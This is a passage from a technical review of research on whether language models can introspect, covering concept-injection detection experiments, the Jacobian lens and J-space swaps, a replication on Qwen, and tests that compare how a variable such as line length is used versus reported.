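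A researcher who asked only the plain question would have missed the model's ability to detect the injection. With that question, the probability that the model would answer yes was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of yes rose to 39.9 percent after an injection but only to 0.8 percent without one. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is about 2.2.

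The reason the document helped is less clear. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the model's weights worked about as well as the correct description. Meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient produced the highest accuracy, 84 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

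Some of the apparent detection may come from a general effect of injection on uncertain answers. Injections barely changed the model's responses to control questions with obvious answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. But on those it answered with uncertainty, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they raised the probability of a wrong yes by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this effect was larger than the effect on the question about injection.

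Pearson-Vogel and colleagues addressed this by testing whether the model could choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured the mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts, which would be 0 bits if the choices were unrelated to the injections and 3.17 bits if every choice were correct. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Random noise would not produce this pattern. However, the researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, and the information weakened in the final layers. The result is therefore better evidence that the model had information about the concept than that the model could report it.

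### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to say "bread" whether or not it detects the injection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something unusual has happened without access to what it was. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 53.9 percent of injections but identified at most 13.9 percent.

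Qwen's wrong guesses were not related in meaning to the injected concepts, although some should have been if the model had partial access to the content. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

Three further experiments separated detection from identification. When the researchers put the injected word into the conversation before asking about it, identification improved more than detection did. When they stopped steering before the model began its reply, detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones (about 43 words in, compared with about 12, for one injection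 layer), which suggests that continued steering gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had, so its answers there may reflect a tendency to say yes to such questions. In control trials at a layer and strength where it answered more accurately about itself, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3 percent of the time. Its detection rate for real injections was higher than either figure, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is genuine.

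The results from the list of nine concepts seem to conflict with this account. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave lasting traces without the model recognising them as an injection. For example, a trace of "death" might make the model more likely to choose "death" from the list, even if no step represents death as the injected concept. We think this reply is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle with concept vectors that directly promote a word. Injections along Jacobian-lens directions, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried, give more direct evidence about which contents a model can report.

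### Gates and routers

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that detection and identification are largely separate. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of components in its MLP layers. "Gate" components normally promote the answer "no". "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the gates, letting the model answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same set of gates.

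To test this, the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They tested identification separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered accuracy on this test much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

They also found that detection doesn't depend only on a single direction that makes the model say yes. They took the difference between two easily detected concepts and injected it in both directions. In 23.3 percent of cases, both versions triggered detection, which a single direction can't explain because a vector and its exact opposite would not both make the model say yes. One direction did, however, account for part of the variation between concepts.

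Zou and colleagues found a similar division in the task with ten positions, using small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Average accuracy at naming the disturbed position ranged from 44 to 66 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in an earlier test.

The researchers identified 32 "gate heads" in each model that influenced whether it reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influenced which position it named. To separate the two roles, they gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection at another. Qwen3 4B named the position from the router heads' run 38 percent of the time and the position from the gate heads' run 2.9 percent of the time.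 When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed outputs, the model often answered "none" even if the router heads still carried the injection's position.

The two studies use the word "gate" for different components. Macar and colleagues found gates in MLP layers and saw little effect when they disabled whole attention layers. The difference may come from the tasks. To report a position, the model must move information from earlier in the text to the point where it answers, and only attention can do that.

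A model that answers "none" may still have the information, because a gate can block the report even when the location is available to later layers.

### An unusual state or an unusual prompt

Singh and colleagues question whether models that pass Lindsey's test are specifically detecting injections. Each of Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model, "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." This pushed the model towards a concept without anyone changing its activations from outside.

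Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished injections from ordinary trials well, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt was unusual. When Singh and colleagues added an option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not prove introspection, which in their sense requires one part of the model to represent something about another. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large, without representing anything about itself. They accept that models could probably learn to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, and they don't claim that models lack introspection.

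Zou and colleagues disagree about what follows. They regard detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection if the report is grounded and internal and isn't a direct translation of the state into words. The two sides differ mainly over what "introspection" should mean, so both could accept the same experimental results. But knowing that something is unusual has limited use for explaining an answer. An investigator who asks why a model broke a line needs a report of the count, and the experiments on anomalies don't show that the model can give one.

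### Three outcomes to score separately

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a way to test a model's reports using questions from existing benchmarks. The experimenter changes part of the model's computation while it processes a question, then asks the model whether anything changed. The method records three outcomes. *Task performance* is whether the model still answers the original question correctly. *Intervention sensitivity* is whether the change affects the model's behaviour or its internal representations. *Intervention reportability* is whether the model can report the change when it could not have inferred it from the text.

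An edit may change the probabilities of many words but leave the correct answer the most likely, so an unchanged answer does not mean the edit had no effect. If an edit damages the answer, the model may report a problem because the answer looks wrong, without having access to the edit itself. If an edit has no effect on later layers, the model has nothing to report, so the lack of a report is not evidence about whether it can report variables that it uses.

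Ferrara's design compares each report with three controls. Sham trials change nothing. A separate copy of the model gets only the visible text, which shows how much an outside reader could infer. Random edits test whether the model detects a particular change or just general disruption. The design matches these to the targeted edits as closely as possible by their effect on the model's predictions, because a random edit of the same size usually does less damage. Only Qwen2.5 7B had a close match, so the comparison with general disruption is strongest for that model.

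Ferrara tested eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, and none could reliably tell an edit from a sham. The largest set of tests covered two models and 11,216 pairs of trials. The table compares their reports with the output of a linear probe trained on their activations.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's report (AUROC) | 0.5005 | 0.5011 | 0.5 |
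| Probe at the edited layer (accuracy) | 95.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Probe at later layers (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With this many trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Ferrara calculated the largest plausible effect. Across both models, the advantage over guessing was less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. The test could also detect a successful report. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report this kind of edit answered correctly on all 100 new edits and all 100 sham trials.

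A yes-or-no score can miss information elsewhere in the answer. Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence ratings were lower after real edits than after shams, and they distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara concludes that current open models cannot introspect on this kind of event. The evidence is strong for the models and edits in the study, but it doesn't contradict the positive results from larger open models. The edits did not insert a concept that the model could name, and Lindsey also found that models detected random vectors much less often than concept vectors. The wording may also matter, since a single document greatly changed the answers in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

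A character count would make a clearer test because it has a value the model could state. If an investigator lowered the internal count by 12, the count in a grounded report should also fall by about 12.

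## Testing whether the variable is held in a reportable form

If the stated count does not move, the model may represent the count it uses for line breaks in a form that its reports cannot draw on. A researcher can look for a reportable form in the activations without asking the model anything. A reportable representation must be able to change what the model says in at least some contexts, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures this effect.

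### How the lens works

A tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and token position passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix lists how strongly each number in the earlier vector affects each number in the final one. Gurnee and colleagues computed such matrices for a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data, and averaged them. The result is one matrix J for each layer:

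J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the end of the network at position t′. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

"Norm" is a rescaling the model always applies before producing output. W is the model's fixed output matrix, and softmax converts the resulting token scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's list of words. Each row of the matrix W × J is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream.

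Averaging the Jacobian over contexts separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of ten contexts. In only one of them, where the text includes a question about how many legs the animal has, the push also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9. A Jacobian from that context alone would label the direction "eight". Averaged over all ten contexts, the effect is 0.3 for "spider" and 0.09 for "eight", so the lens labels it "spider".

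Counting effects on later positions also matters, because "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but may well come a few words later. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens, an older method, to these later positions.

The logit lens leaves out J and treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. This works well in late layers and badly in earlier ones, because the way the network encodes information changes from layer to layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, and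 then showed "legs" and "claws".

### Why the J-space has to be sparse

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and a researcher could build almost any activation from them in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues make membership in the J-space informative by limiting it to activations that a researcher can build from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount.

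If three lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one may be used at a time, the J-space consists of three rays. It is not a linear subspace, because adding a point on one ray to a point on another usually gives a point on neither. If any two vectors may be combined, the J-space is the whole plane and the definition excludes nothing.

If an activation lies off the rays, its J-space component is the nearest point on any of them, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. In a real model, an algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates the component by adding lens vectors one at a time.

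To get the figure of 25, the researchers kept adding lens vectors until the next one improved the match to the activation less than a random direction would. The median stopping point in the middle layers was around 25. These vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

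### Swapping one concept for another

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues work out how much of each lens vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Then:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which recovers the two amounts, c, and σ exchanges them. For example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0), the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation be (2.3, 0.4). The activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant":

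2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4)

After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 2 of "ant":

0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6)

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The activation contains four times as much "spider" as "ant", but its dot products with the two vectors are 2.3 and 1.7. A real activation also has thousands more dimensions, and the swap doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

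The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

### Splitting a concept in two

A successful swap shows that the lens vectors can carry a variable, but the rest of the activation might carry it just as well. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without the lens, using the method Lindsey had used for his injections. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

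The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. Before the model answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category that was not among its ten most likely answers. They counted the swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
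|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The researchers scaled every edit to the same size. The J-space part has 6 to 7 percent of the variance and so about a quarter of the vector's length, which means equal scaling strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows that the J-space part has far more influence on the report for its size, but not how much each part contributes to the report when the model runs unedited.

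The remainder's 5 percent success rate might arise because the remainder influences what the model says without going through the J-space, or because later layers recognise the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues kept the new concept out of the J-space by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every position and layer, to their values from an undisturbed run. The success rate fell to zero.

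This rules out a separate route strong enough to change the answer by itself. But the clamped coordinates still contained the model's original choice. If that choice was soccer, the J-space still represented soccer while the remainder represented rugby, and the model answered "soccer". The test doesn't show what effect the remainder could have if the J-space contained no sport.

The researchers obtained a similar result by injecting concepts. They used a version of Lindsey's prompt about injected thoughts and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the answer came from that earlier representation. When the researchers added a different lens vector to the activations for the question, such as the one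 for "lightning", the model named that concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" elsewhere in its reply.

The J-space parts of the concept vectors worked nearly as well as the lens vectors. The remainders produced few correct reports even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp. Lederman and Mahowald's argument about lasting traces still applies, but it matters less here because the experiment tests whether content can reach the report.

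### Is the result built into the lens?

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so some connection with its reports is to be expected. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. The circularity also affects the split test. The remainder is what is left after removing the directions that promote the concept's name, so by construction a small push along it should have little average effect on that name. The test was still informative, because the average effects of small pushes might not have predicted what large edits do in a particular conversation. But it can't show that the J-space does anything besides prepare words for output.

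Silent reasoning is a better test because the model never outputs the word that the researchers change. In the spider question, "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers wrote 50 similar questions, each with one hidden step, and swapped the hidden concept for a random alternative from the same category. The model's top answer became the one that fit the new concept in 54 percent of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

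They then repeated the split on 90 two-hop questions, this time representing each hidden concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the hidden concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector, made from 25 lens vectors, typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping this part redirected the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the raw lens vectors and 28 percent for the remainder.

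The 28 percent rate could mean that much of the reasoning bypasses the J-space. Clamping the J-space coordinates of the hidden concept at their undisturbed values tests this. Under the clamp, the remainder redirected only 6 percent of answers, so most of its effect had depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-space. That 6 percent could come from a minor direct route or from lens vectors that the clamp did not cover.

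The clamp does not rule out the possibility that the lens vector for China contains some of the vector for Beijing, in which case swapping China for France might change the answer without any reasoning from country to capital. Nanda considers a related possibility, that the model combines a general direction for "Frenchness" with another for "capital city" and gets Paris in a single step. If either were true, the country swap and the capital swap should take effect at similar depths. Gurnee and colleagues found that the country swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the country before it has computed the capital.

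Arithmetic gives even stronger evidence. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to get 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 first topped the lens's list at around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the last layer. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only near the end. The researchers also changed each number using average activations, without the lens, and each edit worked at about the depth where the lens had shown that number.

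In Sonnet 4.5, researchers replaced the values at different steps of the same calculation with 63. Replacing 42 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later layers therefore used the new value in whatever operation came next. If the swap had only made the model more likely to output the word "63", it should have favoured "63" both times.

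A comparison with the tuned lens, which uses a matrix fitted to predict the model's final output, supports the same conclusion. On questions with a hidden step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer and miss the step. The J-lens was worse than both the tuned lens and the logit lens at predicting the next token, but better than either at recovering hidden steps on all six sets of prompts. According to Nanda, this is because a fitted matrix picks up everything that tends to follow from thinking about, say, basketball, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further associations.

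The definition of the lens guarantees some connection with speech, but not that the same directions will carry the intermediate steps of silent calculations. The two-hop and arithmetic experiments are the main evidence that they do.

### One concept, many questions

A declarative variable must be available to many operations, and a single successful swap doesn't establish that. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied the same swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent. When they exchanged "France" for "China", the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia, so each operation had apparently read the country from the same place.

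The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in all. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 cases. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101. However, doubling does more than exchange the two amounts. In the spider example, it would change them from 2 and 0.5 to −1 and 3.5. The extra successes therefore show that the direction was right, but they are weaker evidence of what the model does with ordinary amounts.

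The overall success rate was 40 percent, but it varied widely between categories. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, compared with none of the 48 number swaps. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new one was often further down its list.

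Swaps failed most often when the lens had barely detected the original concept beforehand. The researchers measured detection as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's lens vector, and this similarity predicted success well. A researcher can therefore check it before intervening to judge how informative a failed swap would be. If the similarity is low, the swap changes little of the activation, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the concept plays no part in the computation.

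The network's structure offers some independent support for a shared format. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the directions written by individual MLP neurons in the previous layer no more than random ones. This shows that later parts of the model respond strongly to the lens vectors in general, but not which operations use a particular concept.

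### What the lens can miss

A concept may be missing from the lens's output because the model holds it in a form it can't report, or because the lens detects that concept poorly. The second case is a false negative, which has several causes.

The most obvious limitation is the restriction to single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues developed a *template lens* to deal with this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of the passages and calculated the direction that best distinguished that word's passages from the others.

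The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. In a larger test, the template lens worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer names. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the hidden step, as the tuned lens does, so it can't simply replace the J-lens.

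The concepts that can be found also depend on the model's vocabulary. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia examined Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry without a title. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although deleting them had little effect. The prompts were hand-picked, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If it holds up, a similar concept could go unnoticed in models with English vocabularies because no single English token names it.

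Readouts can also be noisy. Gurnee and colleagues found some positions where the top words made no sense to them, and they could not tell whether the cause was noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something real that they failed to recognise. The lens can also produce false positives. When it breaks down an activation in the arithmetic problem, it sometimes picks out 26 or 29 near the layers where 21 is forming. Even a correct list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the model relates the concepts. Nanda expects errors to matter more when researchers edit activations than when they read them, because an edit along an imperfect direction also adds the error to the activation.

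The first third of the network is a larger blind spot, because readouts there are mostly meaningless. Either those layers hold nothing the model could report, or a single averaged matrix can't capture the effect of so many later layers. One experiment suggests that the model's processing does change at the boundary. The researchers gave the model a blend of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38 out of 100, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

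That measurement did not use the lens, so the boundary is probably a real feature of the model. Earlier layers may still contain reportable variables. The boundary matters for character counting because Claude 3.5 Haiku assembled its count in the first two layers. If Sonnet 4.5 does the same, the lens could not be expected to show the count where it first forms, so any evidence that line wrapping bypasses the J-space has to come from later layers.

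Number words are the hardest case to interpret. All 48 number swaps failed in the broadcast test, and Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a reportable form that doesn't match the lens vectors for their names. In the arithmetic experiment, swapping 21 and 42 worked, so the lens works for some numbers. But swapping 4 or 17, the numbers in the first addition, had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial one. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space, but poor lens vectors for 4 and 17 could produce the same failure.

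To help decide between the explanations, a researcher could locate the number with a method that doesn't depend on the lens, change it, and check whether the calculation and the number the model states when asked also change. If both change, the lens probably missed a reportable representation. If only the calculation changes, the model is probably using a form of the number that its reports don't draw on.

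Nanda gives a reason to expect such forms. A concept that many parts of a model produce and use needs a shared direction, much as programs that exchange data need an agreed format. Since many of those uses end with the model saying the word, the average effect on output points roughly along the shared direction, and the lens can find it. But if only one component writes a variable and only one other reads it, they can use a direction that no other component uses. The lens would miss that variable, and that is the correct result if the test is for whether the variable is held in the shared form.

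### A partial replication on Qwen

Nanda finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results compelling, though he says he already suspected one existed. He considers the lens a useful approximation of it but is less sure about the detailed claims, which may not hold for other models. He expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses for audits than at confirming them.

He, Blank and Bhatia tested the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from 25 passages. Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten passages were enough to beat the older lenses, so the small number is unlikely to be a serious problem. The results were mixed:

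| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing a verbal report with a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising a typing error | Replicated |
| Two-hop questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
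| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. He suggests that the failures in poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the experiments or the limits of a weaker model. For the two-hop questions, he thinks the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, since they involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be related in a simple way.

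These explanations are plausible, but the two-hop result matters for the charge of circularity. On Claude, the country swap took effect before the answer swap, which was evidence that the model reasoned from the country to the answer. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so the successful country swaps could have come from overlap between the country and answer directions. The arithmetic experiment, the clearest separate evidence of silent reasoning on Claude, did not replicate at all. Researchers applying the lens to a new model should therefore compare swaps of the hidden step with swaps of the answer, using questions hard enough to distinguish the two, before concluding that the model holds its intermediate results in the J-space.

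## Comparing tasks that use the same variable

When a swap fails to change a model's behaviour, the lens may have missed the variable, or the behaviour may not depend on the reportable copy of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments that help distinguish these explanations. They keep the text and the variable the same and change only the task, so that the model uses the variable in one condition and reports it in another. If the same swap changes the report but not the behaviour, the lens has found a real representation that the behaviour doesn't seem to need.

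Suppose a swap replaces the value v with w. Its *use effect* is how much it raises the share of trials in which the behaviour fits w, and its *report effect* is the same for what the model says:

use effect = P(behaviour fits w, with swap) − P(behaviour fits w, without swap)

report effect = P(report gives w, with swap) − P(report gives w, without swap)

If the model has a single copy of the variable, swapping it should have a large report effect and a large use effect. If the model uses one copy for its reports and another for its behaviour, swapping the copy used for reports should have a large report effect and a use effect near zero.

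Psychologists have used this design on people. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 1995 experiment in which Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues surrounded discs with larger or smaller circles. This makes the discs look smaller or larger than they are. People misjudged the sizes, but when they reached for a disc, their fingers opened to nearly the right width. Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the judgment involved comparing two discs while the grasp involved only one. When they matched the tasks, the illusion affected both about equally. So when two tasks that share a variable give different results, the cause may be some other difference between the tasks, in language models as well as in people.

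### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They set four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches languages partway through. In each case they swapped the lens vector for the true language with that of another. The results for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French", were:

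| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four conditions, so the swap had something to replace in each.

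The question about a change of language rules out the simple explanation that swaps affect answers to questions but not ordinary text, because the model had to answer a question here too. The researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, so a model that compared this sentence with the swapped-in "French" should have found a match and answered no.

However, the researchers made the swap only at the question tokens, so attention could still retrieve the language from the intact activations at the passage tokens. The results show that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the copy of "Spanish" at the question tokens, but it might depend on another reportable copy at the passage tokens. The answers to the questions about authors and currencies changed to match the swap even though the same intact passage was available, so the tasks do differ in which information they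 use. Extending the swap to the passage tokens would show whether continuation needs any copy in the J-space.

### The length of a line

The line-wrapping experiment used 11 passages set in short lines. The model either continued the passage, said how long the lines were, or gave the first letter of that number. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every token position. For one passage the results were:

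| Task | Number words in the lens | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Wraps at about the right column | Wraps at the same place |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact swap would have given 66, so the answer was off by one. The first-letter question is a less precise test, because every number in the forties or fifties begins with F and every number in the sixties or seventies begins with S. But the model never writes a number there, so the swap can't have worked just by making the model more likely to output a number word. The model must have used the swapped value in a further step.

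The design also makes it less likely that the lens failed to detect the count during wrapping, because the same lens found the count on the same passage when a question required it. Across the 11 passages, number words were almost absent during wrapping, fairly common when the model stated the length, and most common when it needed the first letter.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap does little when the lens barely detects the concept beforehand.

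A second problem is that wrapping depends on the gap between the current count and the line width. If the width is 46 and the current line has reached 43 characters, the swap would change these to 66 and 63, and the gap would still be three. The line could therefore break in the same place even if the model did use these number words for wrapping.

The main evidence that wrapping bypasses the J-space is therefore that the count does not appear in the lens. A better causal test would add a different number's lens vector only at the ends of completed lines, which would change the width without changing the running count.

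### What 11 passages can establish

Gurnee and colleagues describe the wrapping decision as unaffected. If that means that none of the 11 decisions changed, the true rate could still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a proportion from a small sample, has a simple upper limit when there are no changes in n trials:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96, so z² is about 3.84. With 11 trials, the upper limit is 3.84 / 14.84, or about 26 percent. With the eight passages of the language experiment, it would be 32 percent. The researchers would need at least 73 passages with no changes to bring the limit below 5 percent.

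The sample is still large enough to show a difference between the tasks. If all 11 stated lengths followed the swap, the same method would put the true rate between 74 and 100 percent, which doesn't overlap with 0 to 26 percent. So the experiment can support a large report effect and a much smaller use effect, but it can't establish that the use effect is zero. These intervals account only for chance variation among similar passages, not for differences across line lengths or kinds of text.

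### Grammar, spelling and tone

Some variables are harder to swap because they have no obvious numerical value, but a researcher can still check when their names appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and asked it one of two questions beforehand. When they asked it to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, such words appeared at three positions in the passage, and the model answered correctly. The passage had the same tokens both times, so the question must have made the difference.

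The result was the same for tense. The word "past" never appeared in the lens while the model was predicting the next word of a passage set in the past, but it did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more examples covered British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect rarely or never appeared in the lens unless a question required it.

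In all six examples, the model's predictions fit the property whether or not its name appeared in the lens. The examples make it less likely that the line-length result is specific to numbers. Because they involve no intervention, they are evidence about when a label becomes reportable but not about what the label does.

### The converse test

Swapping the reportable copy shows which behaviours depend on that copy, but if a behaviour doesn't change, the swap doesn't identify which representation produces it. Continuing a Spanish passage may be harder to disrupt than answering a question about it, because nearly every word of the passage is evidence that the text will continue in Spanish. A small disturbance could then change the answer but not the continuation, even if both relied on the same variable.

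Neuropsychologists face the same problem when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another, and they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. In a language model, the equivalent is to edit the procedural copy and check that the behaviour changes while the report stays the same. The possible results depend on how the two copies are related:

| Edit | One shared copy | Two independent copies | Reportable copy made from the procedural one |
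|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reportable copy | Both change | Only the report changes | Only the report changes |
| Change the procedural copy | Both change | Only the behaviour changes | Both change |

The swaps in the language and line-length experiments correspond to the first row, so they can't distinguish between the last two columns. The difference matters to an investigator. If the model derives the count it can report from the count it uses for wrapping, a stated line length is evidence about the wrapping process. But if the model computes the two counts separately, the stated length could be right while the wrapping count is wrong.

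To test line length, a researcher could take the edit to the count that moved the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku and apply it while the model continues a passage, then again while it answers a question about the length. If the answer also changes, the researcher could repeat the edit with the number words in the J-space clamped at their undisturbed values. If the line break still moves but the answer no longer changes, that would show that the procedural copy can drive wrapping without going through the reportable one.

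Gurnee and colleagues do not report this test in the main text or the appendices. Their closest experiment is on imagined properties. For example, they showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They then measured both how strongly the lens showed "python" and the output of a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed. They repeated this for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

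The instruction usually raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

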